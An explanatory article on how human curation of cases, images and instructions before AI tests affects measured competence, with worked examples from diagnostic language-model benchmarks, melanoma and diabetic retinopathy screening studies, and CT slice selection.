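# Human Curation Before AI Evaluations and Its Effect on Estimates of Competence

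## What people do before a model is tested, and how to measure its effect

In artificial intelligence (AI) testing, human curation is the selecting, cleaning, completing or framing of input that people do before a model sees it. Every AI test involves some curation, because people choose the cases, discard unusable ones, write the instructions and decide what counts as a right answer. The score therefore depends on both the model and this work, but readers often treat it as a measure of the model's competence alone.

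In medical diagnosis, for example, a language model receives a page with a patient's complaint, history, examination findings and test results, and it names the right disease. But a doctor assembled that page by asking about travel and medicines, ordering the scan that showed the trouble, and leaving out whatever turned out not to matter. A written case like this, with the relevant findings already collected, is called a vignette. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) calls such vignettes "neatly packaged" and warns that tests built on them risk overstating what models can do.

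Their own test shows how little information a doctor may have at the start. They cut each of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* down to an opening of two or three sentences. One opening describes a 29-year-old woman who came into hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, after antimicrobial drugs had not helped. The person or model taking the test had to ask for everything else.

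### From the raw situation to the scored answer

A benchmark is a standardized test for AI systems, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies for the European Commission's research centre, defines it more precisely as a set of test data combined with a measure of performance, which researchers share to compare models. Many benchmarks run automatically, but Eriksson and colleagues point out that people define the tasks, the data and the measure beforehand.

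Before the woman with the sore throat can become an item in such a test, somebody has to pick her out of all the patients hospitals see. Here a journal picked her, and it chooses cases that are hard and instructive. Nori and colleagues note that none of their 304 patients was healthy.

Somebody also has to capture the input, such as a photograph of the throat, a scan, or a recording. For *DynamicDx* (2026), a test of diagnosis from video, researchers kept a published report only if its video showed the sign that brought the patient in, and they trimmed each clip to at most 30 seconds around that sign. A model given such a clip doesn't have to find the moment in a long visit when the sign appeared.

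Next, somebody must gather the facts by questioning the woman, examining her and ordering tests. In a vignette, the doctor has already done this. The data also need cleaning. For *Hx2Dx*, a test built from 1,000 cases in the same journal, Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) converted each report into structured text, kept the units and reference ranges in the laboratory tables, and linked every image to its place in the text, which made the cases tidier than most hospital records.

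The wording of the task can also help the model. Instructions usually tell it that there is a diagnosis to find and what form the answer should take, whereas a patient with a sore throat supplies neither. A person may also divide the task, for example by asking the model to read the scan before asking for the diagnosis. Software can do this too. With advice from physicians, Nori and colleagues built a program that makes one model play five roles, including one that keeps track of hypotheses and one that chooses tests. The program is part of the system under test because it handles each new case without a person's help, but a person who divides each case by hand is curating.

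A grader, which can be a person, a program or a model, compares the answer with a reference diagnosis and decides whether it counts as correct. Grading isn't part of human curation because it comes after the answer, but its rules affect the score, just as a tidy input does. For example, Ravenda and colleagues count a partially correct diagnosis as a success in their main results, reasoning that it would send the patient to the right specialist.

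The same stages occur outside medicine, and they matter more when the system being tested is an agent, meaning a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. In the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, an agent receives a written report of a fault in a public project and has to repair the code, so somebody has already found and described the fault. The agent's own software matters too. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, explains that a test of an agent always tests the model together with its harness, the program that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls.

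In an end-to-end test, the system gets none of this help. It starts from what a real user or workplace would give it and must do every step itself. Few tests fully meet this condition. The test by Nori and colleagues comes closer than a vignette does, yet one of its cases opens by stating that a man's lung images showed opacities and gives a blood value to one decimal place, so somebody had already ordered and read those tests. What counts as end-to-end also depends on the intended use. If a hospital plans to give the model finished charts for a second opinion, the finished chart is the realistic starting point, and a test on vignettes may be quite close to the real job. The same score becomes misleading when someone cites it in favour of a system that will talk to patients before any doctor does.

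### Removing difficulty and repairing a faulty test

Some curation makes a test easier than the work it stands for, but some only removes faults that would fail even a skilled agent. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical jobs done by typed commands. A task there might ask an agent to write a script without saying where to save it, while the grader looks for the script in one particular place, so an agent could do the job perfectly and still fail. Adding the file path to the instructions doesn't make the job itself easier, because the requirement existed only in the grader. To find such faults, Anthropic recommends checking whether two experts would independently agree on who had passed, and whether a known solution gets through the grader. It adds that when a strong model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the cause is more often a broken task than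 an incapable model.

An evaluator can distinguish a fault in a test from a real difficulty of the job by asking whether a competent person doing the job would meet the same obstacle. Doctors see patients who leave out the decisive symptom, so that difficulty is real. Having to guess which file path a hidden checking program expects is a fault, because no programmer has to do that at work. But programmers often get vague requests and have to find out what the customer wants, so completing a task's instructions can remove a real part of the job along with the fault.

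A single decision can both repair a test and remove a real situation from it. Ravenda and colleagues excluded by hand every patient who could not speak at the first meeting, such as those who were comatose or on a breathing tube. Their simulation is a conversation between one doctor and one patient, so an unconscious patient would have made it meaningless. The exclusion fixed that problem, but it also removed cases in which emergency doctors have to get the history from relatives or old records.

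Because Ravenda and colleagues state this exclusion, readers can limit the claim to patients who can talk. They cannot make such an adjustment when curation is undisclosed, and Eriksson and colleagues report that it is often hard to trace how, when and by whom benchmark datasets were created. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capability, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it describes the set-up used to elicit the performance.

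Human curation before a test is separate from two better-known faults of AI tests, leaked answers and grading errors. When test answers leak into training data, the model may have already seen the solution. The US standards institute NIST addresses this problem with blind test data, as described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Grading errors occur after the model responds. For example, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy that served the customer better, but failed the test as written.

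### The curation gap and the matched comparison

The effect of curation needs a number. The curation gap is the score with human curation minus the score on the same cases without it, in percentage points:

curation gap = score with curation − score without curation

An invented example shows where such a gap can come from. A model answers 80% of cases correctly when people have prepared them. Left to prepare the cases itself, it gets the preparation right 60% of the time. After a good preparation it answers as well as before, and after a bad one it still finds the right answer in 5% of cases, by luck or from what little it has. The end-to-end score is then

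0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.48 + 0.02 = 50%

and the curation gap is 30 points. In general, with a preparation rate *p*, an accuracy *a* after good preparation and an accuracy *b* after bad preparation, the gap under these assumptions is (1 − *p*) × (*a* − *b*), here 0.4 × 0.75. A model that prepared 80% of the cases correctly would score 65% and have a gap of 15 points, with no change at all in how well it answers.

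The calculation has a weak spot. It assumes that the model is right on 80% of the cases it manages to prepare, but the 80% is an average over all the cases, including those it cannot prepare. Preparing and answering may well fail on the same patients. A rare disease with confusing symptoms is hard to ask about and hard to recognise. Take 100 cases and keep every average as it was. The result still depends on which cases fail:

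| Where the 20 wrong answers on prepared cases lie | Right among the 60 cases the model prepares well | Right among the other 40 | End-to-end score | Curation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all cases | 48 | 2 | 50% | 30 points |
| All among the 40 cases it prepares badly | 60 | 2 | 62% | 18 points |
| All among the 60 cases it prepares well | 40 | 2 | 42% | 38 points |

The same averages can therefore produce any end-to-end score from 42% to 62%. If the cases that are hard at one step are also hard at the other, which seems more likely, multiplying the two averages underestimates the system's end-to-end score.

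The same thing happens when someone multiplies success rates over repeated attempts. Anthropic notes that an agent with a 75% chance of success per attempt has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. It also notes that success rates differ from task to task. If the rate is 90% on one task and 50% on another, the average is 70%, and cubing that gives 34%. Cubing each rate first and then averaging gives 43%. Errors can also compound within one attempt, because an early mistake changes what the agent sees later, and this has the opposite effect. It's impossible to tell from the separate averages which effect will be larger.

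So the gap has to be measured. A matched comparison tests the same model on the same cases with and without one piece of human help. In the interactive condition of Ravenda and colleagues' comparison, the model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. It can then question a simulated patient, who answers from a script, or request examinations and tests, whose documented results another program looks up. It must give a diagnosis within 50 turns. In the static condition, the same model gets that sentence, the entire script and every result at once. The same grader marks both conditions. Ravenda and colleagues call the difference in scores the gathering loss, and it ranged from about 25 to 37 points across the seven models they tested.

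Pairing the cases also shows how many the model solves only with the help and how many, if any, it solves only without it. The gap is the first number minus the second, divided by the total number of cases. A gap of 30 points on 100 cases could mean that the model lost 30 cases without the help and gained none, or that it lost 40 and gained 10. Ravenda and colleagues used McNemar's test, a statistical test that uses only the cases whose result changed. *KlinikeBench* (2026), a test of 31 models in simulated clinical encounters, reports that some models benefit from talking with the patient, so the gap can be negative for those models.

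A matched comparison can also isolate a single stage. Ravenda and colleagues took the conversations that their best interviewing model had conducted, removed its final diagnosis, and had the other models supply their own. Each model worked from the same questions and answers, so the comparison measured only how well they drew conclusions.

Such designs still leave human help in place on both sides, and some of it is easy to overlook. In the interactive condition of Ravenda and colleagues, a test that the original doctors never ran comes back as unavailable. Nori and colleagues dropped the same rule after early trials because the reply hinted that the requested test was unlikely to help with the diagnosis. Their program now invents a plausible result that fits the rest of the case. *DynamicDx* fills in missing results for the same reason, most of them as normal or not performed. Where the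 rule stays, the model can still benefit from the original doctors' judgement about which tests were worth doing, so the measured gap may be too small. A simulated patient who answers tersely may make the interview harder than a real patient would, and the gap too large.

Many gaps between scores that look like the effect of curation have other causes. In *KlinikeBench*, the best models reach a diagnostic accuracy of up to 90.7% but succeed on fewer than 30% of tasks, because success also requires the model to ask for the relevant history, request suitable examinations and respect limits on its actions. Subtracting one figure from the other would mix the effect of this stricter standard with the effect of missing help. The gap between benchmark results and everyday use has even more mixed causes. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) examines 28 cases in which systems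 did well on benchmarks but disappointed in use. Its explanations include three problems that restoring the human preparation would not fix: measures that poorly reflect the real aim, short-term gains that fade, and averages that hide failures for particular groups.

### Performance and competence

A model may get a low end-to-end score because it lacks the ability in question, or because something incidental kept it from showing an ability it has. Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, from performance, which is what it does when tested. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction for language. For example, a native speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people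 with machines have neglected this distinction and often mistake a superficial obstacle for a deep difference.

He takes the study of infants and animals as his example. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but in experiments they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Their poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees cannot form the sounds of English, so researchers raised one among people who taught it sign language. It still never acquired the grammar, which made a missing competence a better explanation than the inability to speak.

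Firestone proposes three remedies for tests of machines, each supported by an experiment on image recognition. The first is to give the machine human limits. When researchers doctored images to fool classifiers whose input passed through a model of the human retina, the images also fooled people, at least at a glance. The second is to constrain people as the machine is constrained. People tended to agree with a classifier's bizarre labels when they had to choose from its fixed list. The third is to adapt the task separately to people and machines. People can recognise objects from small patches of a picture, but they fail abruptly when the patches shrink below a certain size. Classifiers had seemed to decline gradually, until researchers let them select their own patches and found the same abrupt drop.

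Firestone is concerned with tests that make a system look worse than it is. Human curation mostly raises the opposite suspicion, that the help supplied part of the competence credited to the model. His distinction applies in both directions, and the dispute becomes whether the step people took over is an incidental obstacle or part of the ability claimed for the model. Converting a hospital's file format looks incidental to diagnosis, but asking questions to find out what is wrong does not. Ravenda and colleagues take this view and conclude that their models reason well over complete evidence but are limited in gathering it, which makes gathering a separate competence.

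Some of this loss may occur because nobody has told the model how to question patients. When Nori and colleagues ran ordinary models inside their five-role program, accuracy rose by 11 points on average, although the models had not changed. Part of the shortfall was therefore in performance rather than competence, and better instructions could reduce it. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, which takes up Firestone's distinction between the two, cites similar evidence that the side demands of a task can hide what a model is capable of. A large curation gap shows that the system as tested could not replace the human help, but it does not by itself show that no version of the system could.

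Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that a benchmark result is an inference about capability, never a direct measurement of it, so whoever reports the result should state what being capable at the task means. For a diagnostic model, that would include saying whether the capable doctor it is compared with has met the patient or only read the file.

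### Giving a person the same raw case

That doctor would probably also do worse without the file. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model falls from 80% to 50% when it loses the prepared summary. Whether the drop shows a defect in the model depends on how doctors do on the same cases. If they fall from 85% to 55%, the summary helped them as much, and most of the model's drop reflects the difficulty of the raw case. If they fall only from 85% to 83%, the model depends on help that a doctor can do without. A fair comparison therefore needs four scores, for the person and the model, each with and without the curation.

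Studies that supply all four are hard to find, though some test people in the raw condition. Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians with a median of 12 years' experience, gave them the same short openings as the models, and let them question the same program. The physicians were right in 19.9% of cases, and the best of them in 41%. The OpenAI model o3, with simple instructions, reached 78.6%. But the physicians were all generalists facing cases that a journal had chosen for their difficulty, and in practice they would have referred many of these cases to specialists. The researchers also barred them from search engines and reference works, since the published answers were online. And because the physicians never diagnosed from the full write-ups, we don't know how much accuracy they lost by starting from the short openings.

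In *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated psychiatric hospital, eight human experts beat the strongest specialised medical model by an average of 37 points on five objective measures of clinical competence, and 14 trainees beat it by 27. The models did as well as the experts or better on expressed empathy and diagnostic rigour. Two tests that both start from the unprepared patient can therefore rank people and models in opposite orders, depending on which cases, people and skills they include.

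Health researchers have for years measured a related drop in doctors' performance between tests and practice. They send trained actors, known as standardized patients, into clinics unannounced, and later test the same doctors on the same case. *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* (Sylvia, Xue and colleagues, 2017) used actors who presented the classic symptoms of tuberculosis. Doctors managed 41% of 274 visits correctly, by a lenient definition, and the share was 45 percentage points higher in the later test. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reports a larger difference in Delhi, where doctors recommended a chest X-ray or sputum test 62 percentage points more often in the test than with the actor. Researchers call this the know-do gap, and *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* reports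 that most studies find it.

The know-do gap is separate from the effect of curation. In the Chinese test, one of the researchers played the patient and the doctor had to ask questions, as in practice, so nobody had gathered the facts in advance. The difference was that the doctors knew they were taking a test. The finding is a human example of performance falling short of competence, and a reason not to take a doctor's test result as the standard of ordinary practice. The size of the gap varies a great deal. In *The know-do gap in sick child care in Ethiopia*, health workers knew 39% of the steps they should take with a sick child and carried out 34%, and about a third of them did better in practice than on the test. One reason may be that the written case already mentioned the child's fever, a small piece of curation that lowered test scores because fewer health workers then asked about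 it.

Test conditions can reverse a ranking. In *Comparing Announced with Unannounced Standardized Patients for Assessing Diagnostic Error*, the odds of planning appropriate care were less than half as high for senior doctors who did not know their patients were actors as for final-year students who knew they were being examined. If the senior doctors are more competent, as the researchers assume, the test conditions produced this difference. The same could happen when comparing doctors with a model if one is tested in an exam and the other in a working clinic. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner (2019) calls the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do "anthropofabulation".

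Published human baselines, the scores of people on an AI test, are often too weak to settle such questions. *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (Wei et al., 2025) reviewed 113 baselines and found shortcomings in how researchers had gathered them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends that people work under the same conditions as the AI system, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. This would give both sides the same curation but not always a fair chance, as the physicians without their reference works illustrate. To support a claim about who would do better in a clinic, a test should give the doctor the colleagues and books that a clinic provides, and the model only the help it would get there.

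## Choosing the patients and the images in medical tests

A comparison between a doctor and a model also depends on which cases they both get. In tests on medical images, people decide which patients enter the test and then which of those patients' images count. Either choice can raise or lower a score with no change in the model.

The choice of cases can change a test's sensitivity, which is the share of diseased cases it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of healthy cases it clears. Because each is calculated from a different group of cases, leaving out hard diseased cases raises sensitivity without changing specificity, and leaving out easy healthy cases lowers specificity.

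### Which patients enter the test

Spectrum bias is the distortion that arises when test cases are clearer or more extreme than those seen in practice. Suppose an algorithm catches 95% of obvious melanomas (a dangerous skin cancer) and 60% of subtle ones. In a clinic where 60 of every 100 melanomas are obvious, it catches 81 of them. On a test collection with 90 obvious melanomas and 10 subtle ones, it catches about 92. The same algorithm's measured sensitivity is about 11 points higher on the test collection because fewer of the melanomas are subtle.

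The choice of healthy cases matters as much as the choice of diseased ones. Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis*, tested an algorithm on 603 skin lesions that dermatologists had already decided to biopsy. One dermatologist biopsied about 17 lesions for every melanoma found, and the algorithm's specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly classified as benign, was 45% for that doctor's cases. Another biopsied about two for every melanoma, and the algorithm's specificity was 0% on that doctor's 27 benign lesions, at the same threshold. The second doctor had presumably biopsied only lesions that looked very much like cancer, which left no easy benign cases. Twenty-seven lesions is a small sample, but the difference suggests that measured specificity depends heavily on who picks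 the cases.

Researchers also drop cases on which experts disagree. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, compared eye-screening software with two ophthalmologists who graded each retina independently, and left out every image on which the two disagreed about whether disease was present. They acknowledge that this may overstate the software's accuracy, since images that divide experts are probably hard for software too. The effect could be large because the study had only 19 diseased images, of which the software caught 14, a sensitivity of 74%. If the study had included five more diseased images and the software had missed them all, its sensitivity would have been 58%. Researchers can instead keep disputed cases in the test by asking a third expert to settle them. Scheetz, Koca and colleagues (2021),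 in *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, did this with two retinal specialists.

A third kind of patient selection changes how common the disease is. Researchers often collect many diseased cases because they need enough of them to measure sensitivity at all. That is a sound reason, and it leaves sensitivity and specificity intact as long as the added cases are typical. But it changes the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that really have the disease, which is what a patient with a positive result wants to know. Take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and give it to 1,000 people:

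| | 40% have the disease | 3% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased people | 400 | 30 |
| Diseased people flagged | 360 | 27 |
| Healthy people | 600 | 970 |
| Healthy people flagged | 60 | 97 |
| Positive predictive value | 360 / 420 = 86% | 27 / 124 = 22% |

In general, with sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and disease rate *d*,

positive predictive value = *sd* / (*sd* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*))

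Overall accuracy is 90% in both columns and gives no warning of the difference.

Disease rates can differ greatly between published studies. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, a review by Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), lists one study in which 653 of 1,571 lesions (42%) were melanomas and another in which one clinic contributed 140 melanomas among 4,635 lesions (3%). At that clinic, the software caught 95% of the melanomas and cleared 59% of the other lesions. Of the 1,985 lesions it flagged, 133 were melanomas, a positive predictive value of about 7%. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a disease rate of 42%, the value would have been 62%.

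The Danish eye software shows a similar contrast. Its positive predictive value was 31% in the general practices that Krogh and colleagues studied, where few patients had the disease. They cite an earlier study that found a value of 74% for the same software in Danish hospitals, where the disease is more common. The two studies also differed in other ways, so the disease rate may not explain the whole difference.

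### Prospective studies of melanoma

In a retrospective test, researchers can choose stored images already knowing the diagnosis. A prospective study enrols patients as they arrive, before anyone knows their diagnosis, which prevents researchers from choosing cases by diagnosis but still allows other kinds of selection.

Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues found 11 prospective studies of melanoma diagnosis from dermoscopy, a magnified view of the skin, with more than 2,500 patients in total. AI alone averaged 80.9% sensitivity and 75.6% specificity, while dermatologists averaged 78.6% and 75.2%. AI sensitivity ranged from 16.4% to 100%. Its average is an unweighted mean of ten results, four of which come from one study that tested two software versions at two clinics. In the three studies that tested AI and dermatologists side by side, AI had higher specificity and similar or lower sensitivity.

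All 11 studies enrolled consecutive patients, but nine included only lesions that were pigmented, made of pigment-producing cells, or already under suspicion. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues expect this selection to affect sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions. The measured sensitivity is probably too high because the studies left out melanomas that looked harmless, and the measured specificity is probably too low because they also left out the many plainly benign spots that a clinic sees.

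Only one study with AI results avoided this preselection, and it supplied four of the ten results. Its software had a sensitivity of 95% to 100% and a specificity of 59% to 81%. These figures don't suggest that performance collapses on ordinary patients, and the sensitivity is higher than the expected bias would suggest. But the doctors in the study didn't biopsy every lesion. If both they and the software mistook a melanoma for a harmless mole, the study could have counted it as a benign lesion correctly cleared. A preselected study in which every lesion goes to the laboratory avoids this error, so removing the preselection can introduce a different bias.

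Marchetti and colleagues provide the best evidence that selection can have little effect on estimates of competence. Their algorithm had won a 2020 competition on stored images, where its area under the curve was 0.854. (This measure is the chance that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) On newly enrolled patients it scored 0.857. To check for bias in their recruitment, the researchers also ran the algorithm on 408 lesions that the clinic had biopsied in the same period but not enrolled. It scored 0.862 and caught all 25 melanomas.

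Neither the competition's choice of images nor the doctors' choice of participants had inflated the result. Still, a dermatologist had thought every lesion worth a biopsy. That selection is realistic for software meant to advise dermatologists at that point, but the result doesn't carry over to an app that people use on their own moles.

### Photographs from patients

In *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier*, Han, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues (2022) tested a classifier that distinguishes 184 skin disorders. They used photographs from hospitals in Edinburgh and Seoul and 1,282 photographs that people had posted to a melanoma forum on Reddit. The classifier's first answer was right for 64.0% of the Edinburgh images, 54.5% of the Seoul images and 39.2% of the Reddit images.

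The researchers' breakdown suggests that poor-quality photographs account for only a small part of the fall. The classifier was right on 43.2% of the 787 Reddit photographs of adequate quality and 32.9% of the 495 others. Discarding every inadequate photograph would therefore have raised its score by 4 points, from 39.2% to 43.2%, and left it 11 to 21 points below the hospital results. The rest of the difference must have other causes, such as the mix of diseases. The Edinburgh collection covers 10 kinds of lesion and the Reddit collection 62. In Edinburgh 37% of cases were malignant, against about 10% on Reddit. The correct answers were also determined differently, by specialists' votes for the Reddit cases and by laboratory tests for the hospital cancers.

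Six general physicians who read the same Reddit photographs were right on 35.8% of the adequate ones and 38.4% of the inadequate ones, so poor image quality did not lower their accuracy. Blurred photographs count as a real part of the job because competent doctors face them too, and doctors can cope with them although this classifier could not.

Newer models are closer to specialists in accuracy. McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, reports a study by Anriot and colleagues in which the model PanDerm named the right type of lesion from the image alone in 72.2% of cases, compared with 56.7% for an older kind of network and 74.2% for dermatologists with more than ten years' experience of dermoscopy. The study aimed at realistic conditions, but according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World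 Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, its 652 physicians worked through a bank of 1,117 standardized cases, so someone had chosen and prepared those too. Developers can also try to correct for selection afterwards. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) attempts this by accounting for the different conditions seen in each clinical setting.

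### The Danish retinal study

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye, and patients may lose their sight if nobody finds the damage in time. Screening programmes therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes. Some of these images are ungradable, meaning that expert graders judge them too poor to read, for example because the patient moved or a cataract blocked the view.

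In Krogh and colleagues' study, staff at ten Danish general practices took the photographs without the eye drops that widen the pupil. RetinaLyze, a commercial program, checked the photographs for red spots and returned green for none, yellow for a few, red for several and grey for a photograph it could not use. About six weeks later, an eye clinic photographed the same patients again with drops, and ophthalmologists graded the clinic's photographs.

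The second visit makes the study unusually informative. When experts grade the same photograph as the software, an unreadable one has no right answer, and researchers can only drop it or guess. Here the right answer came from a separate, better photograph, so the researchers could score the software on all 336 images and then again without the 62 that quality experts had judged ungradable. Subtracting the second set of counts from the first gives the result on the discarded images, which the published comparison does not list:

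| Images | Diseased images flagged | Sensitivity | Healthy images cleared | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 336 | 14 of 19 | 73.7% | 286 of 317 | 90.2% |
| The 274 kept | 12 of 15 | 80.0% | 230 of 259 | 88.8% |
| The 62 removed | 2 of 4 | 50.0% | 56 of 58 | 96.6% |

The curation gap in sensitivity is 6.3 points, but it depends on only four excluded images that showed disease. The software caught two of them. If it had caught three, the gap would have been about 1 point, and if it had caught none, almost 17. The 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true values compatible with the data, are 51% to 88% for all images and 52% to 96% for the images kept, so they overlap almost completely. For the four excluded images alone, the interval is about 7% to 93%. The results suggest that poor images made the software miss more disease, but they don't establish it.

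Specificity, by contrast, was higher on the bad photographs than on the good ones. This is probably because the program searches for red spots, and blurred photographs show fewer of them. It therefore tends to return green, which is correct for most patients because most are healthy. It flagged 4 of the 62 poor images, against 41 of the other 274. The skin classifier behaved similarly on poor Reddit photographs. At its more sensitive setting, it caught fewer suspected cancers (53% against 74%) and cleared more benign lesions (83% against 73%). The overall accuracy of such a system could even rise on worse pictures.

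RetinaLyze did not return grey for any of the photographs. The staff had been trained to judge quality and told to retake bad pictures, but they knew that the software was supposed to catch them. Krogh and colleagues report that a few staff relied on the software and did not check the pictures themselves. The camera displayed each new photograph for only two seconds, and staff had to reopen it for a closer look.

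The experts' verdict of "ungradable" was itself uncertain. Two quality controllers agreed on 89.2% of the images, and the researchers counted every disagreement as ungradable. This rule made 18.6% of the images ungradable, but for more than half of these, one of the two experts had considered the photograph readable. Excluding only the images that both experts rejected would have removed fewer than half as many. The study had also excluded patients over 70, partly because older eyes are harder to photograph, so the choice of patients had already reduced the number of ungradable images.

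### What to do with an ungradable image

Leaving out ungradable images is a common convention that predates current AI systems. Piyasena, Murthy and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy*, pooled 21 studies in which people graded retinal photographs. They excluded all ungradable images because the studies defined them differently. After that exclusion, sensitivity was 86% whether or not the patients had received eye drops. The figures match partly because of the exclusion, since one purpose of the drops is to make more images readable, and a comparison limited to readable images cannot show that benefit. Piyasena and colleagues recommend drops for patients whose first photographs are ungradable.

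Excluded patients can also differ systematically from those who remain. Scheetz and colleagues screened 236 people with diabetes at Australian clinics and left 33 out of the main analysis, mostly because small pupils or cataracts had spoiled the photographs. Those 33 had a median age of 65 and had had diabetes for a median of 20 years, compared with 56 and 13 years for the people who remained. Long-standing diabetes makes retinal damage more likely, so the damage was probably more common in the excluded group.

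The software had a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 87.7% on the remaining 203 people. Scheetz and colleagues then added the missing patients back under two extreme assumptions. Sensitivity would fall to 85.9% if all of them had the disease. If none of them had it, specificity would fall to 76.1%, because the software had flagged most of them. Reporting these limits requires no new data, and readers can see from them how much the exclusion could have inflated the estimates.

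A clinic can also treat an unreadable photograph as a positive result and send the patient to a specialist. The Australian researchers did this for any image that the software itself rejected, following national referral guidelines. Staff can instead retake the photograph, as they did in the Australian clinics when the first attempt was poor.

Data from a Chinese eye hospital show how much the choice matters. Li, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning from “passive feeding” to “selective eating” of real-world data*, ran a system that detects deposits and leaked material in the retina on 2,960 images, of which 317 were of poor quality. Disease was present in 24.6% of the poor images and only 7.2% of the good ones. The first two rows below follow from their published percentages, and the other two apply different rules to the same counts:

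| What happens to the 317 poor images | Diseased images flagged | Sensitivity | Healthy images cleared | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system reads them | 228 of 268 | 85% | 2,619 of 2,692 | 97% |
| The evaluator leaves them out | 182 of 190 | 96% | 2,404 of 2,453 | 98% |
| The clinic refers them all | 260 of 268 | 97% | 2,404 of 2,692 | 89% |
| Nobody follows them up | 182 of 268 | 68% | 2,643 of 2,692 | 98% |

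The evaluator who leaves out the poor images reports a sensitivity of 96%. A clinic gets close to that only if it refers the patients whose images were poor, and it then sends 288 healthy cases to a specialist instead of 73. If the clinic only discards the images, it finds just 68% of the disease, less than it would find if the system read every image. Retaking the photographs falls between these outcomes. If a second attempt fixed half of the poor images and the clinic referred the rest, sensitivity would be about 96% and specificity about 94%, assuming the system read the retaken images as accurately as the good ones.

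Across five such comparisons, covering three eye conditions and two hospitals, removing poor images raised sensitivity by 6 to 11 points. These counts are much larger than the Danish ones and support the same conclusion about missed disease, but the results on false alarms differ. The Chinese systems had lower specificity on poor images than on good ones in every comparison, down to 67% in one case, so the Danish software's tendency to give poor images a reassuring green result isn't a general rule.

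### Slices of a scan and regions of tissue

Choosing an image from a CT or MRI scan can amount to finding the disease. Each scan is a stack of cross-sections through the body, often hundreds, and a small tumour may appear in only a few. *XGLASS* (Glöckler and Ropinski, 2026) reports that test collections for models that read flat images usually represent such a scan by a single relevant slice that an expert picked by hand. A model that receives this slice doesn't have to search the scan, and it also gets a hint that the slice shows something relevant.

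Similarly, a pathologist who crops a test image from a digitized tissue slide has already found the cells that matter, because the whole slide is far too large to view in full detail at once. *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* (2026) makes the same criticism of benchmarks that start from one or a few chosen views, and tests agents on complete radiology and pathology studies instead.

Searching a whole scan gives a model many more chances to go wrong than judging a single slice. Suppose a model wrongly reports a tumour in 5% of healthy slices, and a scan counts as positive if any slice does. The model would be right about a single healthy slice 95% of the time, but if its errors were independent, it would correctly clear a scan of 48 healthy slices only about 9% of the time (0.95⁴⁸). Real errors are not independent, because neighbouring slices look alike, so the true figure would be higher than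 9% but still below 95%.

Erickson and Salehi (2026) encountered this problem in *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*. They showed models about 48 slices from each chest CT scan, one at a time, and asked about 18 possible findings. For each finding, they took the highest probability from any slice as the answer for the scan. The general model Qwen3.8-27B answered yes to 88% of the questions, although only 17% of the findings were present.

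The same researchers measured how much easier the task becomes once a radiologist has read the scan. Qwen3.8-27B and Clef, a model built on it, reached an area under the curve of about 0.99 on the same 18 findings when given written reports instead of images. On the scans themselves, Clef reached 0.75 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.67. The comparison is not fully matched, because the 1,000 reports and the 100 scans came only partly from the same patients. It also favours the reports, since the correct answers were extracted from reports. A report does more than select slices, because it includes what the radiologist saw. Erickson and Salehi cite an earlier evaluation that comes closer to isolating the effect of the scan's third dimension. Average scores in that evaluation fell from 0.84 on findings in flat images to 0.69 on whole CT and MRI volumes, though the tasks differed at each step.

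Matched comparisons of a few slices with the whole scan give mixed results. In *XGLASS*, three models read either all 240 slices of a chest scan or the 30 that a selection program ranked highest. With 30 slices, the F1 score of Google's medical model MedGemma rose from 0.288 to 0.414, and the other two models improved by 8 and 11 points. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most of the diseased slices and raises few false alarms.)

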